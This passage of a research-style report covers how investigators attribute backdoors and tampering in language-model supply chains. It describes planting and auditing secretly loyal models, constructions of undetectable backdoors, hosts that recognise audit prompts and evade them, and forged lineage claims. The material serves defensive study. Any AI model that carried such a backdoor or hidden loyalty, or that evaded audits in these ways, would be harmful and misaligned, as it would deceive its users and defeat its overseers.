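The tool relies on the base model being clean, so the investigator should test the developer's release first. It also can't find poisoned training data that doesn't resemble the behaviour it causes. Banerjee and Aarne describe research in which a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in its training data. In another attack, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

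### Auditing with and without the data

The tracing methods start from a bad answer somebody has noticed. Lamerton and Roger studied what auditors can find when nobody has noticed one. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage harmful actions that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. In all other conversations, the models behaved normally.

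Auditors who could only question the models found almost nothing. The researchers tried five techniques, such as asking directly about hidden loyalties or writing the start of an answer for the model to continue, with 30 runs for each model and level of prior knowledge. Auditors who did not know the politician's name never succeeded, even when they knew which conversations activated the behaviour. Auditors who knew the name succeeded in at most 17% of runs. Zero successes in 30 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. The auditors did not examine the models' weights, and Lamerton and Roger suggest that methods that do might work better.

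Even a correct suspicion was hard to confirm. An automated auditor that knew both the name and the activating conditions elicited the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its attempts on the three trained models. But the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of attempts before it had any of this training. Before accusing whoever trained a model, an investigator would therefore have to run the same test on the previous version.

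Access to the training data helped considerably. The researchers mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had a language model rate 100 random samples for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated samples came from the poisoned set. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated samples did. These numbers are very small, but the auditor didn't need to know the politician or the trigger, and one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation. An attacker might still avoid detection by using data that looks harmless.

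### From an example to its supplier

Suppose CodeTracer finds 20 files in the fine-tuner's data that disable certificate checks for the company, and the behaviour disappears when the fine-tuner trains without them. That would be good evidence that the behaviour entered during fine-tuning and that these files caused it, but whoever supplied them may have done nothing wrong.

Gao and colleagues consider an attacker who puts malicious code in public repositories and makes them look popular so that people collecting training data will choose them. A data seller who selects well-rated repositories would unknowingly pass on the malicious code. Similarly, Jia and colleagues note that a malicious client in federated learning may be a genuine participant whose machine an attacker has taken over. The files could even be the company's own sample code, with no attacker involved.

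CodeTracer relies on users to report bad answers honestly, so a competitor could submit fabricated code that resembles a rival's contribution and have the tool trace it to the rival. Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review each report before tracing begins. At that stage, the investigator can also check that the model produces the reported code.

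## Evidence about the company that runs the model

The software firm that bought the coding assistant sees only the host's answers, but it can compare them with answers from a trusted copy of the model. These comparisons can show that a hosted model behaves differently from the published one, but they seldom show why.

### What a host can change

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the host's software then picks a token. Settings such as temperature control how often the software picks a less likely one. A host can therefore alter the model's answers without changing the weights, and it may do so by mistake, to save money or to cause harm.

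| What the host changes | Fault | Economy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The software rounds more than intended | Selling a 4-bit model as the 16-bit one | Loading a quantized file built to misbehave |
| Model | Requests go to the wrong server | Selling a small model under a larger one's name | Loading a copy with a backdoor |
| System prompt | An update adds the wrong instructions | Asking for shorter answers, which cost less to produce | Telling the model to disable certificate checks for one company |
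| Sampling settings | The software ignores the temperature the customer chose | Cutting answers off early | Little use against a chosen victim |
| Serving software | A programming error distorts the probabilities | Reusing stored answers to similar requests | Editing answers before the customer sees them |

A model's answers alone rarely show where in the supply chain it was changed. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) notes that text can't prove which component changed or whether the change was intentional. xAI could attribute Grok's odd replies to an edited system prompt because its staff, unlike its customers, could read the prompt.

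The motive to save money is clearest among resellers, also called relays, which pass requests on to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. A reseller could also have made the change, so a buyer who uses one can't assume the host is responsible.

### Model Equality Testing

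*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adapts the two-sample test, a standard statistical tool, to hosted models. The auditor sends each prompt several times, with the same settings, to both the host and a reference copy of the published weights, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model.

To measure this, let *k* be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

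MMD = average *k* between two reference answers + average *k* between two host answers − 2 × (average *k* between a reference answer and a host answer).

If the models are the same, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two host answers at 14, and a reference answer and a host answer at 9. The MMD is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8.

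To see whether chance could explain an MMD of 8, the auditor randomly splits all the answers into two new groups and calculates the MMD again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the MMD gets when the groups differ only by chance. If the original value exceeds 99% of the values from the random splits, the difference is significant at the 1% level.

In trials with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model (one whose word choices contain a hidden statistical pattern). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An auditor may therefore notice that someone trained a model further but not know what the training was for.

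In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested four Llama models hosted by nine companies, for a total of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one host). An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version. Eleven of the 31 (35%) failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test, and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

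Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's answers also seemed less varied than the reference model's. A lower temperature would have that effect, so the failure doesn't show that Perplexity ran a different model.

### Later audits

Newer tests use very short answers, which makes them cheaper. Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, tested seven ways of reaching DeepSeek models in August 2026. They sent each of 12 prompts 50 times, asked for one token, and compared the results with the probabilities reported by DeepSeek's own service. Their score is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

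*D* = Σ *q*(*a*) log [*q*(*a*) ÷ *p*(*a*)],

where *q*(*a*) is how often the tested service gives answer *a* and *p*(*a*) is its probability in the reference. Identical distributions score zero. DeepSeek's service, which they included as a control, scored −0.0007 after a correction for the small sample. All six outside services deviated significantly, with scores from 0.12 to 0.57.

The figures of six out of six and 11 out of 31 come from different tests of different models, so they don't show that hosts have become less faithful. The scores had little relation to how well the services answered difficult science questions, so a deviation may break a promise to the customer without making the answers worse.

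*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. Asked 30 times for a random number from 1 to 100, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max always answered 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. Bruckner put ten such questions to 165 models in four languages, for $34 in total. The auditor needs only the answers and a reference service to compare them with.

The test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors at the threshold where the two error rates were equal. With about 120 queries, both rates were 10.6%. Even 7.3% is high for an accusation. If 50 hosts out of 1,000 served the wrong model, the test would correctly flag about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 honest hosts. The 7.3% figure also comes from comparing two halves of the same service's answers, and the test was less accurate when the reference came from another host.

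Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. In ten pairs, the hosts' answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. The paper overstates this result by describing the ten pairs as further apart than two distinct models typically are. Bruckner lists harmless explanations for the differences, such as updated weights and permitted quantization. Answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, were indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model, which could add a party to an investigation.

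*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a similar test of resellers. The test consists of five multiple-choice questions, each asked 50 times, and costs less than five cents. For 16 current models, it reliably distinguished the advertised model from each of the other 15.

The researchers then kept the right model and changed only its settings or system prompt. The test still accepted Claude Sonnet 5.5 at least 69% of the time after small changes, such as a neutral system prompt. It accepted DeepSeek's model at most 1% of the time after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer directly. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the reseller swapped the model.

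The same method can identify the most likely substitute from a list of candidates. In simulations with at least 30 answers per question, it was always right. But when used under the assumption of a complete substitution, it always selects one of the candidates, even if the reseller has only added a system prompt.

### Watching for the moment of change

An auditor without a reference copy can compare a host with its own past. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten hosts for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of the likeliest first tokens, which vary slightly even when nothing has changed. For two periods, they calculate

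*S* = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|,

and use random shuffles to judge whether *S* is unusually large. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. A year of hourly checks would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. The monitoring found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes, among others. However, only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large reseller, returned probabilities.

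*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its answers alone. The researchers look for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token, but tiny variations in the calculation make it alternate between the two. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, so that only one appears. For most of the hosted models they tried, the researchers found such prompts with fewer than 1,500 requests.

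Neither method can distinguish a new model from new chips or software, but both can show when a change happened. If the coding assistant began to disable certificate checks on the day the host's probabilities shifted, and the files on the hub had stayed the same, the change was probably made at the hosting stage. This works only if someone started monitoring before that day.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

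In April 2026, Moonshot released a different kind of test for companies that host its open Kimi models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users kept reporting odd benchmark scores for an earlier model, K2 Thinking. Wrong sampling settings caused many of these cases, so Moonshot made its own service enforce the right ones. It then noticed a large gap between its service and an outside service on another benchmark, and found similar gaps at many hosts. Moonshot feared that people would lose trust in open models if they couldn't tell a weak model from a badly run one.

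The verifier has six checks:

- *Pre-verification* tests whether the host enforces the required settings, such as temperature. The host must pass before the other checks start.
- *OCRBench* takes five minutes and shows whether image input works at all.
- *MMMU Pro* uses varied images to test how the host prepares them for the model.
- *AIME2025* consists of competition maths problems that need long answers. These expose damage from quantization and errors in the intermediate results that the software stores while it writes.
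- *K2VV ToolCall* tests whether the model calls outside tools at the right moments and in the right format.
- *SWE-Bench* sets complete programming tasks. Moonshot has not released this check because it depends on a separate test environment.

A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Unlike a single measure of distance, the test results can help locate the fault. For example, if a host passes the image checks but fails the long maths problems, the fault is more likely to be in its quantization than in its image software. Moonshot also works with the developers of common serving programs to fix errors in those programs.

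The verifier is much less useful against sabotage. A coding assistant that disables certificate validation for one company could pass all six checks, because none is likely to involve that company. Moonshot also sells access to its own models, so it competes with the hosts it tests, although outsiders can repeat the five checks it has released.

### Audits that need the host's help

A host can provide stronger evidence if it agrees to prove how it produced its answers. Proving all of them would be far too slow. Gao, Liang and Guestrin cite a system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier with 68 million weights. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, therefore have the host prove only a random sample:

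1. The host publishes a commitment to the weights of the full-precision model.
2. For every answer, it also commits to the numbers from which its software chose each token.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. After receiving the answers, the auditor asks the host to prove how far those numbers are from the ones the full-precision model would have produced.

Ordinary rounding produces small, predictable distances. Heavier quantization spreads them out, and a different model makes them much larger. The researchers report that the method reliably separated honest from dishonest hosts and slowed the service by about 1%.

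If a host cheats on a share *α* of requests and each check of a dishonest answer catches it with probability *d*, the chance of missing the cheating in *N* checks is

(1 − *αd*)ᴺ.

With *α* = 10% and *d* = 1%, about 3,000 checks bring this below 5%. The researchers assume that a dishonest host cheats on at least 10% of requests, since cheating on fewer would save little money. That assumption does not fit sabotage. If a host altered one answer in 100,000, a sample of 3,000 would have a 3% chance of including an altered answer. The proof also applies to the model the host committed to, so an auditor would need to confirm that this was the published model.

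Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, proposed another approach in October 2026. Some hosts show customers a short summary of the model's reasoning next to its answer. Before the service opens, a trusted auditor assigns each model a secret list containing about 30% of its vocabulary, and trains an adapter that makes the model favour those tokens in its summaries. Later, the auditor needs only a summary and the name of the advertised model to calculate

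*Z* = (*C* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*,

where *C* is the number of listed tokens in the summary, and *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. A different model favours other tokens and should get a lower score.

The researchers tried this on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, not on a commercial service. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of genuine summaries, the test caught 99.9% of substitutions on maths questions, 97.5% on general ones and 100% on code. It was much worse at detecting quantized copies of the smallest model, and caught only 3.6% of the 8-bit version's code summaries. Bilingual rewriting of the summaries reduced detection of substitutions to 79% on average. When the researchers trained a substitute to imitate the watermarked summaries, the test accepted up to 62.9% of its forgeries.

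A host could also use the advertised model to write the summary and a different model to write the answer. The researchers acknowledge that their test verifies only the summary, so it would not verify the coding assistant's code, which is in the answer.

### Hosts that recognise a test

A dishonest host can send any prompt that looks like an audit to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. If the audit prompts are public, the host can identify them with a simple lookup. Wu and colleagues point out that keeping the prompts secret only delays this, since the host can study them after receiving them.

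A host can also mix two models at random. If it uses the substitute for a share *π* of requests, customers see the distribution

(1 − *π*) *P*_advertised + *π* *P*_substitute,

which moves closer to the advertised model as *π* shrinks. Miao and colleagues can estimate *π* from enough answers. In simulations of an even mixture, the typical error was about six percentage points with 50 answers per question. But the estimate covers only the requests in the audit, which the host may treat differently from the rest.

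Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that Model Equality Testing can miss changes to a model even when the host doesn't try to hide them. For smaller models, its chance of detecting quantization stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, far lower than in the original trials. They also measured large differences between copies of the same model at a reputable host and concluded that ordinary differences in serving software can produce false alarms.

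Auditors can make their requests harder to recognise. Bruckner argues that simple questions can be reworded endlessly, and that a host would nearly have to run the model to imitate it on every version. This helps against a host that cuts costs for all its customers, but not against one that targets a single company, because that host only needs to recognise the company.

Secure hardware lets the customer avoid this problem by checking the machine instead of sampling its answers. The host runs the model in a trusted execution environment, and before sending a request, the customer's program checks the chip's attestation of the loaded software and files. If the hash of the weights matches the one the converter signed, the host is running the converter's weights for that request, whether or not the request is a test.

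For this to work, the attestation has to cover the template, system prompt and sampling settings as well as the weights. The customer's encrypted connection must also end inside the trusted environment. Otherwise, the host could pass the request to another machine or edit the answer on its way back. As with training, the method requires trusting the chip maker and can't rule out a backdoor from an earlier stage.

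Speed and expense are also obstacles. Guo and colleagues put the slowdown at about 20% on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Only certain NVIDIA hardware supports the method for GPUs, so hosts that rely on Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's AI chips would have to redesign their systems at considerable expense.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Even a host that can inspect everything may take weeks to find out why its model has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025. The complaints looked like normal variation at first, and the company did not investigate until late August. It eventually found three separate faults.

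On 5 August, Anthropic's system began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how the company spread its traffic increased the share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

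On 25 August, a faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began giving high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was harder to find. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers corrected what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. That exposed an older error in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. The error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on.

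Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company withdrew the faulty changes between 2 and 12 September, and finished correcting the routing on all platforms by 18 September. It could not reproduce the compiler error on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there as a precaution.

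Anthropic had the weights, the server records and a list of its own recent changes. An outside auditor would have had contradictory answers from different users and platforms, and could easily have concluded that Anthropic was secretly lowering quality to save money. The company denies ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. The compiler case also shows that the change that reveals a fault may not be the one that introduced it, since Anthropic's update exposed an error in the compiler.

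### When a mismatch points to the host

Suppose the software firm sends the host the same request that produced the unsafe code, and repeats it until it has 200 answers. It then runs the third party's 4-bit files on its own machine and collects another 200 answers to that request, using the same template, system prompt and sampling settings. The host's version disables the certificate check in 60 answers, and the firm's copy never does.

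Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the gap implicates the host only if the host started from those files. It may have downloaded an earlier upload or another converter's version that already contained the behaviour. Files can also be faulty before a host downloads them. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines quantized models in public registries that don't work at all. The firm therefore needs the host's download records, or at least a hash of the file the host loaded. If the firm used a reseller, it also has to repeat the test directly with the host.

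The firm could falsely accuse the host if it uses the wrong reference. If it compared the host's model with the fine-tuner's 16-bit release, any difference might come from the third party's conversion. Even with the right files, different serving software can change the answers slightly, so the firm should check whether the unsafe behaviour itself differs, not only the wording.

If the firm's copy disables the check as often as the host's version does, the host probably didn't cause the problem, and investigators can turn to the earlier stages. That result clears the host only for this request and the day of the test. The host could still have added an instruction that affects a different company, even if the two versions matched on a thousand unrelated prompts.

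## Why the evidence often fails to single out one party

After testing the earlier versions, checking the signatures and comparing the host's answers with its own copy, the software firm may still have two or three suspects. Some changes are fairly easy to locate, such as an altered chat template. For changes to the weights, six claims support the view that attribution is largely unsolved:

1. Different histories can end in the same model, or in models that nobody can tell apart.
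2. Intermediate versions and training data are usually missing.
3. The party with the best records is often a suspect.
4. Later processing can weaken the traces of a change, and people can forge them.
5. Investigators often learn of a change late and know only part of the trigger.
6. Finding the stage doesn't identify the person.

Each claim holds often enough to matter, but each also has an answer that limits how far it reaches.

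### Indistinguishable histories

A training program usually works out how each example in a small batch would change the weights, then applies the average. Different batches can have nearly the same average. Two examples that would raise a weight by 1 and 3, for instance, have the same average effect on it as two that would each raise it by 2. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a trainer can therefore reach practically the same weights from datasets with no examples in common. A dishonest fine-tuner could falsify the record of a training run by replacing each batch that contains poisoned examples with a harmless one that has almost the same effect.

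Such forgeries have so far been easy to spot. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) studied attacks in which the forger draws many random batches from the permitted examples and keeps the one that best reproduces the recorded result. When a checker repeats the step with the forged batch, the weights differ slightly from the recorded ones, and they found that this error was often several orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest repetitions on different hardware. Batches that match exactly may exist, but the researchers suspect that finding one made of valid examples is infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that statistical tests on the claimed batches could also expose a forged history.

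All of these checks require a record of the training run. If nobody saved the checkpoints and batches, the weights alone can't show which of several possible histories produced them.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, such as in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

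Let *h* be a model from honest training and *h*′ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *T* that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, the difference

|P(*T*(*h*′) = 1) − P(*T*(*h*) = 1)|

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Goldwasser and colleagues prove one theorem for tests that see only the model's answers (black-box access) and another for tests that also see the weights and training data (white-box access).

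The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The trainer can add a signature checker to any model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally on them. Someone with the private key can alter an input slightly to make the signature valid, and the checker then controls the output. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

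The white-box theorem covers a simpler kind of network, called random Fourier features, which answers yes or no according to the sign of

*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂ cos(2π(*g*₂·*x* + *b*₂)) + …,

where *x* is the input. The trainer draws the *g*s and *b*s at random and learns only the *w*s from data. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector *k* and draws the *g*s so that each *g*ᵢ·*k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle:

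cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·(*x* + *k*) + *b*ᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)).

Every term changes sign, so the answer flips. To anyone who doesn't know *k*, the *g*s look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. The trainer can plant the backdoor while using the agreed program and data, so a proof of correct training would miss it unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

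*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor built with only two standard Python libraries. The paper's statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models.

These proofs don't show that every real backdoor is untraceable. The white-box proof applies to networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, whereas language models have many layers and training changes all of them. The black-box proof applies to any model, but Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker from someone who reads the weights. They also think that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, so a stranger who only writes bad training examples doesn't get the same protection.

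The theorems also concern an auditor who has only the model and doesn't know the trigger. But the software firm has already seen the assistant disable a certificate check, and it can replay that request on every earlier version. In the white-box construction, one observed trigger is enough to activate the backdoor on any other input. The theorems also don't rule out identifying the trainer through emails, login records or payments.

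Newer work studies networks closer to those people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a faint pattern in the last layers of a finished image classifier and cover it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing noise with the pattern from noise alone is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, a standard statistical problem that researchers believe is infeasible to solve. On a common set of test images, the backdoor's trigger worked more than 93% of the time, though accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. An investigator with the original weights would see that the model had been changed, but would have no efficient way to tell from the weights whether the change was harmful.

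For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives a similar guarantee, but only if the trainer also obfuscates the model, rewriting it so that nobody can work out how it operates. Choudhary and colleagues call this kind of obfuscation impractical.

### Missing versions and data

A model's history can have gaps even when no one is trying to hide anything. Ogawa and colleagues note that a model's declared lineage can become inaccurate when a third party re-uploads it. They also consider a company that pays a vendor to fine-tune a model and can use the result only through the vendor's service. If the vendor updates the model, the company can't easily check whether the new version still comes from the base model it ordered.

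Losing part of the training data can mislead an investigator as much as losing all of it. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a backdoor planted in AI agents that use outside tools. The backdoor never worked with 40 poisoned examples, worked 1.02% of the time with 80, and worked 97.13% of the time with 100, which was 2.5% of the data. If only 80 of those 100 examples had survived, an investigator who retrained the model on them might have concluded that the data was harmless.

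Investigators need only the versions from just before and just after the change, not a complete archive. But someone who has tampered with a model has good reason not to publish the version that would reveal the tampering. Tools such as CodeTracer search the training data, which often only the fine-tuner has.

### Records in the hands of suspects

Gao and colleagues designed CodeTracer for the company that did the fine-tuning, so the investigator is also a possible culprit. The tool looks for files that outsiders planted in the company's data, and would not reveal an employee who had edited the weights. Gao and colleagues also consider only bad code caused by an attack, though they acknowledge that bad code can have other causes, such as unbalanced training data, which might be the company's own mistake.

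A suspect's records can still be good evidence, because they may contain something damaging and other companies' records may confirm or contradict them. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's test records each supplied details that the other company lacked. But OpenAI was willing to come forward. A company that denies involvement can withhold its records or release only some of them, and outsiders may not know what is missing.

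### Weakened and forged traces

Heavy fine-tuning can erase the similarities that lineage tests rely on. Zhang and colleagues compared several tests on models derived from Llama 2. One test, which compares weights directly, gave a score of 0.998 to a model with 370 million tokens of further training, but only 0.505 to a model with 700 billion. Their own attention-based method still matched the second model to the original.

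Better tests solve part of the problem, but a test that gives nearly the same result after fine-tuning, merging and quantization can't show which of those steps introduced a backdoor. Some tests also fail when someone tries to defeat them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examined fingerprints, distinctive responses that let a developer recognise its own model. For most existing schemes, it found an attack that worked almost every time.

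Forgery is a greater danger to innocent parties. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, studied disputes in which an accuser says that somebody stole its model. The accuser gives a judge a set of unusual inputs and its own model's answers to them. The judge then runs the inputs on the suspect's model. If the share of matching answers is above a threshold, the judge concludes that the suspect's model came from the accuser's.

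A dishonest accuser can prepare inputs that many unrelated models get wrong in the same way. These are adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a classifier err, and they often fool models other than the one they were made for. To make this more likely, the accuser trains a few models independently and adjusts each image until it fools all of them. The accuser doesn't need access to the suspect's model and can even register the evidence before that model exists, so timestamping the evidence doesn't protect against a false accusation.

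Liu and colleagues reviewed 16 ownership schemes and tested attacks on several of the best known. In realistic settings, false ownership claims succeeded against every scheme and model they tried, including Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition. Raising the threshold for accepting a claim makes false claims harder, but also makes it easier for a real thief to escape detection by altering the stolen model.

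Those tests involved image classifiers, but similar attacks work on language models. *SELF* (2025) describes specially chosen inputs that made Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B appear related to Meta's Llama2-7B without changing either model. *RAFP* (2025) considers an attacker who puts a fingerprint on the web, waits for a developer to train on it, and claims the finished model. The researchers suggest that developers use longer fingerprints and remove duplicate text from their training data.

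All of these attacks depend on inputs that the accuser prepared, so investigators can avoid many of the attacks by choosing their own inputs. *FIT-Print* (2025) proposes fingerprints designed to resist false claims. In the experiments on these attacks, the attackers forged evidence of ownership or lineage, not of a backdoor's origin. Forged lineage could still add an innocent developer to the list of suspects.

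### Late discovery

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. According to Krebs on Security (2021), intruders had slipped test code into an Orion update by October 2019 and a working backdoor by February 2020. The attack became public in December 2020. SC Media reports that SolarWinds later identified two customer support inquiries that appeared to be related to the attack, so there had been earlier chances to discover it.

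A model's misbehaviour may be even harder to recognise if it doesn't follow a fixed rule. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a secretly loyal model that judges for itself when to act, so investigators may have no trigger to replay. To confirm the loyalty, they would have to test the model in many situations and rule out ordinary variation in its answers.

The same article gives some reasons for optimism. The list of people and organisations that an attacker might want a model to serve is long but finite, so investigators can test for the most likely ones. Teaching a model a general loyalty probably takes more data than teaching it a simple backdoor, which leaves more for investigators to find. And if a model is public, other people may have kept copies of its earlier versions. Late discovery hurts an investigation more when the model is hosted, because the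 host may have replaced the model or deleted its logs by then.

### From a stage to a person

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), a paper on models that learn by trial and error, uses the term "point of infection" for the earliest compromised stage of the supply chain. If a developer trains a model with a library that somebody has tampered with, the backdoor enters the model during training, but the point of infection is the library.

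Investigators sometimes identify a person, as in the ByteDance case, but the suspects there were employees using the company's own machines. On a public hub, similar evidence may lead only to an account that anyone could have opened.

### Weighing the evidence on the coding assistant

This example uses invented probabilities to show how these problems combine in the coding-assistant case. Suppose that the disabled certificate checks come from exactly one party's stage, and that the investigator starts with 15% for the developer, 30% for the fine-tuner, 35% for the converter and 20% for the host. The converter starts highest because, as Fogel and colleagues point out, tampering with a chat template requires only the ability to publish a file that others will download.

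Bayes' rule then says to multiply each suspect's probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that suspect were the source, and to rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. The investigator obtains three pieces of evidence:

- *A matching signature.* The files that the host loads match the converter's signature. This is certain if the source is one of the other three. If it is the host, the chance is 50%, because a host can change a model's behaviour without touching the signed files. *DiffusionHijack* (2026), for example, describes an attack on image generators that alters the random number generator and leaves the weights identical to the official release.
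- *A clean upstream test.* The fine-tuner's 16-bit release writes safe code. This is certain if the source is the converter or the host. If it is the developer or the fine-tuner, the chance is 10%, because the test might lack part of the trigger, or the behaviour might appear only after rounding.
- *A clean host audit.* The software firm runs the converter's files itself, and they disable the checks as often as the host's service does. This is certain unless the source is the host. In that case the chance is 10%, because the firm might have copied an altered template from the host.

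| Source | At the start | After the signature | After the upstream test | After the host audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 15% | 16.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Fine-tuner | 30% | 33.3% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Converter | 35% | 38.9% | 70.7% | 86.4% |
| Host | 20% | 11.1% | 20.2% | 2.5% |

The upstream test is the main reason the fine-tuner's probability is low. If the investigators know less about the trigger and have a 40% chance of missing the behaviour, the converter's final probability drops to 65% and the fine-tuner's rises to 22%.

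Now suppose the fine-tuner has withdrawn its 16-bit release and nobody kept a copy. The investigator can test only the developer's base model, which is clean. The final probabilities are 2.2% for the developer, 44.4% for the fine-tuner, 51.9% for the converter and 1.5% for the host. The small gap between the fine-tuner and the converter comes entirely from the starting guesses of 30% for the fine-tuner and 35% for the converter. Further audits of the host can't widen the gap, because the results would be the same whichever of the two was responsible.

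More evidence can also create false confidence. Suppose the fine-tuner's release is available after all, and three laboratories test it and find nothing. If their tests were independent, the chance of all three missing the behaviour when it was present would be 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. The fine-tuner's probability would fall below 0.1% and the converter's would rise to 97%. But if all three used the same request, and it lacked part of the trigger, the second and third tests would add no information. The fine-tuner's probability would still be 7.4%, about 90 times as high as investigators would think if they assumed the tests were independent.

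To avoid this mistake, the investigator has to ask how likely each result is given the earlier ones:

P(*s* | *E*₁, *E*₂, *E*₃) ∝ P(*s*) × P(*E*₁ | *s*) × P(*E*₂ | *s*, *E*₁) × P(*E*₃ | *s*, *E*₁, *E*₂),

where *s* is a suspect, the *E*s are the pieces of evidence and ∝ means "is proportional to". The signature and the host audit in the example may be related in this way. A host that changed only its template would pass the signature check, and it is also the host whose template the firm might copy.

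The 86.4% is the probability that the change entered at the converter's stage, which is higher than the probability that the converter made the change. If there is a 20% chance that somebody else was using the converter's account, the probability that the converter made the change falls to 69%.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

Two attacks on ordinary software show the difference between finding the stage where a program was changed and finding the person who changed it. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains how the SolarWinds intruders changed Orion. They installed a tool on a server that built Orion from its source code, and the tool checked every second whether a build was running. When a build started, the tool replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, then restored the original when the build finished. It also checked that it was replacing the expected version of the file,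 since a failed build might have led SolarWinds' engineers to investigate.

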